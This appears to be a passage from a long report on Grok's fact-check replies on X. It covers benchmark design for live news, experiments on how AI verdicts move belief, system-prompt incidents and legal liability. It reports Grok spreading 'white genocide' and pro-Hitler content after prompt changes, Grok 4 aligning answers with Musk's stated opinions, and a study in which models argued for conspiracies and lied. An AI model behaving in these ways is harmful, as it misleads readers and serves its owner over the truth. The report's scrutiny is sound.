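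At 15 minutes, one hour, six hours, a day and three days after the event, software would save the thread and everything a wide set of searches returned. Each model would later answer from these saved copies. Searching afterwards with a date filter isn't good enough, because these filters let later pages through, according to research that Lu and Setiawan cite. When they tried to date 5,565 pieces of evidence themselves, they found a date they trusted on the page or in its address for only 40%. *OpenFC* (2026), a system for training fact-checking models, discards any page dated after its cutoff or without a clear date. This keeps out later information but could also remove an undated police statement, which a copy saved at the time would preserve.

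The events must also be newer than the models' training data. Without evidence, the model in Lu and Setiawan's study recognised 42% of true claims as true. When Lu and Setiawan replaced the names with placeholders, the figure fell to 13%, which suggests that the names had helped the model recall how the stories ended. Its overall accuracy fell by only three points because it answered "false" more often and most of the claims were false.

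Each snapshot needs its own answer key. Three fact-checkers would use only the saved material to rate the claim true, false, mixed or unverified, and the results would include how often they agreed. A second key would record what investigators established later. A bot whose answer matches the later key but not the earlier one probably guessed.

In an accuracy test, models should answer each question at least ten times, with the question worded in several ways, one of which contains a false detail. The test should report both the average error rate and the share of posts with at least one wrong answer.

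Scoring could use the penalties from the bridge example, with 10 points for a wrong verdict and 2 for an unnecessary "unverified". An "unverified" that matches the evidence would carry no penalty, and a true or false verdict without enough evidence would count as wrong. Suppose the evidence settles 30 of 100 claims after an hour and 90 after a day. A bot that always answers "unverified" would get 60 penalty points after an hour, which may be hard to beat, and 180 after a day, when a competent bot should do much better.

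Saved search results make the comparison fair, but they don't test how well each bot searches, and retrieval caused most of the errors on same-day news. Researchers should also record the public bot's replies to real users at the same five times. They shouldn't tag the bot themselves under live posts, because any wrong answer they triggered would add to the misinformation.

The test needs many events as well as many posts. With 1,000 unrelated posts and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about two points. But errors on posts about the same event tend to be correlated. If the 1,000 posts came from 40 events and errors within an event had a correlation of 0.1, the sample would be only as precise as one of about 294 unrelated posts, and the margin would rise to more than three points.

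Finally, researchers should weight errors by views, dividing the views of wrong replies by the views of all replies. Suppose 99 replies get 44 views each, the median that Bobek and colleagues found, and one gets 50,000. If five replies are wrong, the ordinary error rate is 5%. The weighted rate is 92% if the popular reply is among them and 0.4% if it isn't. Because one reply can change the weighted rate this much, researchers should publish both rates and list the most-viewed errors individually. Even then, view counts would miss anyone who saw only a screenshot.

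## What the replies do to readers

Most of Grok's replies get very few readers. In spring 2025, the median reply had 44 views and no likes. Bobek and colleagues think this is probably because most requests came inside existing threads, where casual readers are less likely to see the answer.

A few wrong replies have nevertheless spread much further, such as Grok's misdating of the "No Kings" protest footage. Senator Ted Cruz made the same error, though he may have relied on the draft Community Note rather than Grok. Users also used one of Grok's mistakes about Gaza against the French lawmaker Aymeric Caron.

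A low median doesn't rule out such cases, because it describes only the middle reply. If one reply in 10,000 got a million views and the other 9,999 got 44 each, the median would still be 44, but the popular reply would account for about 69% of all views. At roughly 8,000 fact-check requests a day, the rate in early 2026, Grok would produce about 290 such replies a year.

People also choose which replies to share. In the thread The Quint followed about two Indian states, the original poster answered critics with a screenshot of Grok's verdict on the post: "no agenda, just numbers talking".

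### How far a verdict moves belief

Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Participants saw AI fact-checks, sometimes with the bot's name. Their beliefs became more accurate, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking.

In one of the largest of those studies, led by Cameron Martel of Johns Hopkins University, more than 14,000 Americans saw true and false headlines, some with warning labels from fact-checkers. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%, according to *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026). Those figures are a benchmark for professional checks in general, and Renault's effects needn't match them exactly.

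Participants' responses to a fact-check differed by party when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Republicans were presumably more receptive to Grok because they use it more. Every reply on X appears under the bot's name, so the test in which participants knew the source was Grok is closer to what users see there.

A second experiment shows what happens when the bot is wrong. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, asked 705 Americans to rate their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, question a chatbot about each headline, and then rate it again. There were two chatbots, both running on GPT-5.1 with web search. One searched mainly left-leaning outlets and the other mainly right-leaning ones, and both were instructed to hold matching political views. In the paper's first study everyone used both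 bots, while in its second each person chose one.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People followed both right and wrong verdicts. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when a bot correctly called it true. The effect was at least twice as large as that of calling a false headline true. This supports the earlier concern about Grok's denials that real photographs were genuine, although the experiment used headlines and the bots made relatively few mistakes.

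Based on the first study's figures, a bot that always answers "true" or "false" would raise average trust in true headlines if it were right just over half the time. But if losing a point of trust to an error does four times as much harm as gaining a point does good, the bot would have to be right about 80% of the time for the good to equal the harm. A good bot could be that accurate on old claims, but perhaps not in the first hours after an attack.

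Nobody rated the headlines twice without using a bot, so some of the change in answers may have come from a few participants thinking again or guessing what the researchers wanted. That can't explain why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the other. The results are more encouraging than those of DeVerna and colleagues, who tested an older version of ChatGPT that recognised few true headlines.

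### Different parties, different bots

People tend to pick a bot that suits their politics. In a study by He and colleagues that offered a choice of bots, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Rand, who co-wrote the study of Grok and Perplexity, reports that in real requests on X between February and September 2025, Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok for fact-checks, while Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity.

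Both groups asked more often about posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely as Democrats to have a post questioned. Both bots also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often. Renault and colleagues note that earlier research using professional fact-checkers and crowds found the same pattern. Republicans who ask Grok about a post from their own side will therefore often hear that it is wrong.

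Grok's Republican following doesn't seem to depend on it giving conservative answers. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study in which Americans judged how models released by late summer 2025 handled contentious political questions and rated Grok the most left-wing.

He and colleagues found that a bot's politics made little difference to how much it changed people's minds. The only exception was true headlines that favoured the other side, where a bot that seemed politically distant raised trust less than one that seemed moderate. The bots in the study were unfamiliar and had no famous owner, which may explain why this result seems to differ from the party split over Grok. People may react more to Grok's reputation, and to Musk's, than to the slant of a particular answer.

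Rand describes the risk as "different political tribes, different AI referees". So far, though, the experiments suggest that partisanship affects which bots people choose more than how much they resist bots from the other side.

### AI labels on false statements by Trump

An AI label may persuade some Republicans better than one from professional fact-checkers. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, recruited 1,450 Republicans in September 2025 and showed them a simulated Facebook feed. The posts endorsed real statements by President Trump, 12 of them misleading and five true. Each post carried, at random, a label from fact-checkers, other users or AI, or no label.

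In the full report, *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, participants reacted to, reposted or commented on 57.5% of the misleading posts that had no label. An AI label reduced this by 2.3 percentage points, a label from other users by 2.1, and a label from fact-checkers by 1.0, though the last reduction could have been chance. These figures leave out the 241 people who didn't engage with any post.

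AI labels' lead over fact-checkers' labels remained when Hegemann included those people or weighted the sample to resemble Republicans nationally, but the lead of other users' labels did not. Labels in general also widened the gap in engagement between true and misleading posts from 1.5 to 4.4 points.

The effect is small: for every 1,000 views of a misleading post, an AI label would prevent about 23 of 575 interactions. An angry comment counted the same as an approving repost, so the total doesn't show how much less people spread the claim. The label was also part of the post, like a Community Note, whereas Grok's answer appears below it among the other replies. The study is therefore better evidence of what X could do with AI labels than of what Grok's replies do now.

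### Do people trust a machine more than an expert?

Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than other sources. In a 2019 survey that the report cites, 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers tended to favour one side. But a 2020 experiment found that AI labels made Republicans more willing to share false news, so attitudes have either changed or depend heavily on the wording and the product. A 2023 study of Americans in general found no significant difference in effectiveness between fact-checking organisations, crowds and AI.

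Martel and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans preferred experts to ordinary people as judges of content. But a jury of ordinary people could earn as much trust as experts, or more, if it was large, had equal numbers from each political side and had discussed the case. Reply bots have no jury. Community Notes meets part of this standard because it requires agreement between people who usually disagree, but its raters don't deliberate together.

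Glauser notes that much less is known about how the public sees AI fact-checks. The trust people report may also be a poor guide to their behavior. In Martel's experiment with warning labels, even people with little trust in fact-checkers shared over 16% less misinformation when they saw the labels. So people who call Grok unreliable may still believe its answers.

### Testing replies on live news

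Survey experiments rarely use claims that are still in doubt. He and colleagues took their false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the bots to cite such sites where possible. Hegemann used statements whose accuracy was already known. These choices make the results possible to score, but they leave out the shortage of evidence that makes breaking news hard to fact-check.

Costello and colleagues ran two experiments soon after the shootings of Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk. The first involved 472 people, 3 to 11 days after the attempt on Trump's life, and the second involved 1,042 people, 6 to 8 days after Kirk's death. In both, talking to an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs, with no reliable difference by political party.

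The AI was less effective at building trust in the official account. After the Kirk shooting, it raised that trust by about five points compared with an unrelated conversation. After the attempt on Trump, any gain was too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because officials had not yet given a clear explanation. A bot may be able to weaken a rumour before there is an established explanation to replace it.

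Some evidence suggests that the effect carries over to later events. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a gunman hid on Trump's property. People who had earlier talked to the AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden from most people. But the follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

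Even these experiments did not cover the first three days, and a private conversation gives an AI more opportunity to persuade than one short reply in a thread.

### What happens in real threads

Grok may make it safer to challenge a post. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that called on Grok or quoted it. The subjects included vaccines, election denial and supposedly staged mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the people who wrote their own corrections had been personally attacked, compared with none of those who used Grok.

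The real difference is probably smaller. The study included only corrections that had received at least one reply. When somebody tags Grok, Grok's answer could be that reply, so some people in the Grok group may have had no response from a human. The group also included people who had only asked whether a claim was true, which is less provocative than telling a stranger they are wrong. People who write their own corrections may also be more combative to begin with.

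The study didn't measure whether the original posters deleted anything or whether onlookers stopped sharing the claim. A displayed Community Note does reduce later reposts, but it may not change the poster's habits (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026). A less prominent reply with a few dozen views seems unlikely to do better, although a direct public answer might embarrass a poster in a way that a note doesn't.

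Some evidence from an artificial social network suggests that replies can influence the people who receive them. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who received personalised replies from a bot moved an average of 0.35 points towards the accurate answer on the study's rating scale, compared with 0.1 for those without the bot. But Grok replies to the person who tagged it, who is often already sceptical, and the people who believe the post may never see the reply.

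### Quick answers and early endings

Speed and range of languages are part of the case for reply bots, but their ability to confirm true claims may be more valuable. Wack and Warren cite an analysis of 67 experimental articles, which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news, and experiments in which fact-checks and media-literacy lessons lowered belief in accurate information as well as misinformation. A bot that answers "true" when the evidence is good can counter that doubt, and He and colleagues found that such answers raised trust considerably.

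The argument against these replies is that they can also persuade readers of errors. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief. Participants found the AI more informative when it argued for the conspiracy, and trusted AI more afterwards. The models were allowed to lie, unlike an ordinary reply bot, but readers can't easily tell a deliberate falsehood from an honest mistake.

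Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Neither remedy fully works for breaking news, because most people who ask Grok a question won't see a correction unless X sends them one, and a model told to be accurate can still repeat a false report that it treats as true.

Critics also worry that a quick answer stops people from looking further, but there is very little evidence on this. Community Notes activity fell after Grok began answering in threads, which is consistent with that worry but has other possible explanations.

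The bot's effect on inquiry depends on what people would have done without it. Even a moderately reliable answer helps people who would have believed the post and scrolled on, but those who would have opened a local news site or waited for the police to confirm the report may be worse off. X could find out which group is larger by delaying Grok's answers to a random sample of requests and recording how many people open a news link or repost the claim while they wait.

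## Who sets the bot's instructions and who answers for its errors

An operator can change every answer at once, because the software places the same instructions ahead of each request. If a new line in those instructions spoiled one answer in fifty, the bot would give about 160 bad replies a day at the early 2026 rate of about 8,000 fact-check requests. Unlike random mistakes, these errors will tend to be biased in the same direction. Asking again offers little protection, because the next reply follows the same instructions.

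### "White genocide" in a baseball thread

On 14 May 2025 a baseball podcast asked Grok about the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok's answer brought up "white genocide", a false claim about the treatment of white people in South Africa. Grok did the same in other unrelated threads for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

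xAI explained two days later that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3.15 am Pacific time. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement, which describes the change as directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's code review, and xAI did not name the person responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The company promised tighter review and began publishing its prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted.

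Outsiders can't confirm this account, but it fits what users saw. A search for baseball statistics would be unlikely to return South African politics, but an instruction attached to every request could bring the subject into any answer. The change was easy to spot because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected only questions about one politician, each answer might have passed for an ordinary judgement.

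### The instruction to distrust the media

In July 2025 an update added instructions for Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims and to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Grok soon praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", RTÉ reported. xAI withdrew a directive on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The company also removed posts and said it was acting to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

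It is hard to tell how much the media line contributed to this. xAI later blamed a different line, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't precisely understand their system prompts. An instruction may therefore affect much more than its wording suggests.

Read literally, the instruction about the media applies to opinions, not to a photographer's record of when and where something happened. But a model could easily apply it to news reports in general and discount the organisations most likely to have checked the footage. Nobody has published a test comparing responses to the same requests with and without the instruction, so its effect on fact-checks is unknown.

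A model's answers can also favour its owner without any instruction. In July 2025 xAI acknowledged that when people asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it sometimes searched for what the company or Elon Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. According to Willison, xAI changed the prompt and published the change. People ask the reply bot much the same question, as one user did about the Glasgow fire.

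### What the published prompts show

Outsiders can read a line in the published prompts, such as the one about the media, object to it, and see when the company's public copy changes. A researcher could also run the same claims through xAI's developer interface with and without that line and compare the verdicts. This test would be more informative than reading the prompt, though the interface may not run the same model or search tools as the bot.

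The public copy of xAI's prompts has been incomplete at least once. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line xAI blamed for the July replies had never appeared in the published history. The company was copying prompts to the public page by hand. Willison recommended publishing them automatically whenever they changed, which would prevent such omissions if outsiders could trust the automatic process.

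The prompts also leave out much of what determines an answer, including the training data, how the search tools rank sources, and any filter that checks a reply before it appears. For example, xAI traced the habit of looking up Musk's opinions to the model's own reasoning, so reading the prompt beforehand would not have revealed it.

### One owner, several companies

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, according to the *S-1/A* it filed for its stock market listing. xAI became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

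SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, names SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company based in Austin, Texas, as the operator. The terms exclude Grok on X, where users must accept X's own terms. X's developer agreement names X Corp. as the contracting company for most of the world and X Internet Unlimited Company, in Dublin, for the European Union and the United Kingdom. X has told the UK Parliament that the Dublin company's board is ultimately responsible for compliance. Someone who wants to complain about a reply therefore faces at least three companies with the same owner.

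### Who profits from a viral fake

The company that owns Grok also owns X, where the posts it checks appear. X pays creators according to views, likes and shares, so a fake war video can earn money, and it may draw more viewers when many people ask Grok about it. Grok also helps sell subscriptions, and its model learns partly from posts on X. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the SpaceX unit containing both X and xAI brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026.

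None of this shows that the company tunes Grok to protect viral posts. Grok often rejects them, and it did not change its verdict on the burning canals in Tehran when X's head of product told it to. X also has a commercial reason to limit fakes, since SpaceX warns investors that problematic content could drive users away. But outsiders cannot check how the company weighs these interests, because it controls the instructions, the search records and the data on who saw what.

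During the Iran war, X announced that anyone who posted AI-generated videos of the conflict without disclosing that they were AI would lose creator payments for 90 days. The ceasefire came 39 days after the first strikes, so an account suspended from payments early on would have earned nothing more from the fighting. But the rule, as RTÉ describes it, covered only undisclosed AI video. It would not have applied to the real footage of the Glasgow fire that had a false caption, or to clips from video games, and it did not address Grok's own errors.

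On 5 March 2026, Musk advised people to fact-check posts with Grok. Three days later, Grok placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv. RTÉ asked X about this and other wrong answers and got no response. Musk's advice is hard to reconcile with SpaceXSI's current terms for its own apps, in which the company tells users to do their own research and not to "rely on Output as the truth".

### The Campact order

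A German court has held Grok's operator responsible for a false reply. On 6 August 2025, the @grok account gave a German user a list of institutions that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning organisation, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. The reply cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and went to court.

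LG Hamburg's *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025* (2025), a preliminary injunction from the city's regional court, prohibits xAI from spreading a claim made by Grok. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The judges reasoned that the claim was damaging in its context, so xAI had to show that it was true, and xAI had submitted nothing. They also held that AI authorship made no difference, because Grok describes its answers as based on facts, which leads readers to give them particular weight, and because xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on its account.

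The order is a limited precedent because it is an interim decision, made without a hearing, and xAI didn't contest the facts. The court also relied on the reply's close connection to Germany, since it was in German, addressed German readers and concerned a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the judges did not base jurisdiction on Grok's general availability in the country. An English reply about an Australian would not have the same connection to Germany.

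Other German courts have since reasoned similarly about different products. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court granted an interim injunction against Google over AI-written search summaries that made false statements about two publishers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* says the court held Google directly responsible even though an algorithm had produced the text. Earlier that month, according to CMS's *Germany*, a court ruled against a company that had denied responsibility for its chatbot's statements after the chatbot made false claims about medical specialist titles.

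### A post, a reply and a note

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The statute counts anyone who helped create or develop the information as its provider. The operator's own model generates Grok's replies, so this protection looks doubtful for them. An operator could still argue that a reply that only summarises users' posts passes on information those users provided.

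SpaceX seems aware of the difference between hosting content and writing it. In a filing, it tells investors that it relies on Section 230 and similar laws for activities "including linking, caching, ranking, recommending and hosting". The list doesn't mention writing, though it isn't exhaustive. SpaceX also warns in the filing that inaccurate or harmful output from Grok could expose it to legal liability.

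The same thread can contain text in quite different legal positions. The last two columns are partly inference, particularly for notes:

| Text | Who writes it | Section 230 in the US | EU protection for hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's post | The user | Generally protects X | Protects X unless it knows the post is illegal and fails to act quickly |
| Volunteer's displayed note | The volunteer, though X's software selects it | Probably protects X | Probably protects X on the same condition |
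| Displayed note from X's own AI writer | X's software | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Grok's reply | The operator's model, after a user's request | Doubtful | Doubtful, since the Hamburg court treated the reply as the operator's own statement |

X's own bot wrote more than half of the Community Notes displayed in June 2026. The bot is still the author of a note that people approve, so X may have taken on more legal responsibility for Community Notes than it had when volunteers wrote them all.

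An American plaintiff who overcomes a Section 230 defense still has to prove fault. A public figure must show that the company knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is difficult when no employee saw the reply before it appeared. A private person, such as the retired banker whom Grok named as a murder suspect, usually has to prove only negligence. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 over a false accusation that ChatGPT generated, partly because the user had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the accusation. That user was in a private chat, whereas strangers reading a public thread may not have seen any warning.

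### Disclaimers, prompts and corrections

Disclaimers are a weaker defence against someone who never used the bot. The banker had not agreed to any terms when Grok accused him. Google argued in a Munich court that most users know to verify AI answers, but the court found that Google's tool had made "independent, new, and substantive statements", according to Currier. An operator whose owner recommends the bot for fact-checking will also struggle to argue that nobody should take its answers as fact.

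Another defence is to blame the person who asked. X's terms have treated both prompts and outputs as the user's content since 15 January 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. That contract may settle matters between X and the user, but it can't take away a third person's right to complain. The defence is very weak when the user only asked "is this true?", but stronger when the user deliberately baited the bot into an accusation and so helped to cause the harm.

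A quick correction is the operator's best argument, since it can stop a false accusation before many people see it. xAI couldn't make that argument in the Hamburg case because Grok's reply was still online seven weeks after it appeared. Heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that after the injunction, Grok correctly told a reporter that taxes don't fund Campact. Grok mentioned that misinformation was circulating, but acknowledged its own part only when asked. This single test doesn't show that Grok would never repeat the claim.

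Operators can fairly object that liability for every mistake would push them towards vague answers or refusals. But some precautions, such as declining to name a suspect until the police or a court has done so, deprive readers of very little.

### Errors that give nobody a case

Most of Grok's wrong answers about war footage contain no accusation against a person or organization. The false claim that the Minab video came from Kabul misled readers about the deaths of schoolchildren, but an ordinary reader can't sue over that. A broadcaster whose pictures Grok wrongly labeled fake might be able to sue. For the other errors, any remedy would have to come from regulators.

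The European Commission opened an investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), lists the questions, chiefly whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform. The Commission's main concern is sexualised images of real people, including possible child abuse material, and the announcement doesn't mention false fact-checks. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December 2026.

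The European Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 is a separate matter. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the deceptive paid blue ticks and a poor advertising archive among the reasons. The Commission approved X's plan to comply in July 2026 (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported in September that X was still asking an EU court to annul the fine and that the US government had applied to support X.

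The Grok investigation could still affect fact-checking, because it may settle whether X must include the bot in its yearly risk assessments. X has filed three of these assessments without covering Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a closely related system, so X should have included it. If the Commission agrees, it could ask X how often the bot gives wrong verdicts in the first hours of a crisis and what the company does about them. But Vergnolle doubts that the law will work against disinformation if the Commission can't enforce it against child abuse images, where there is much less dispute about what is illegal.
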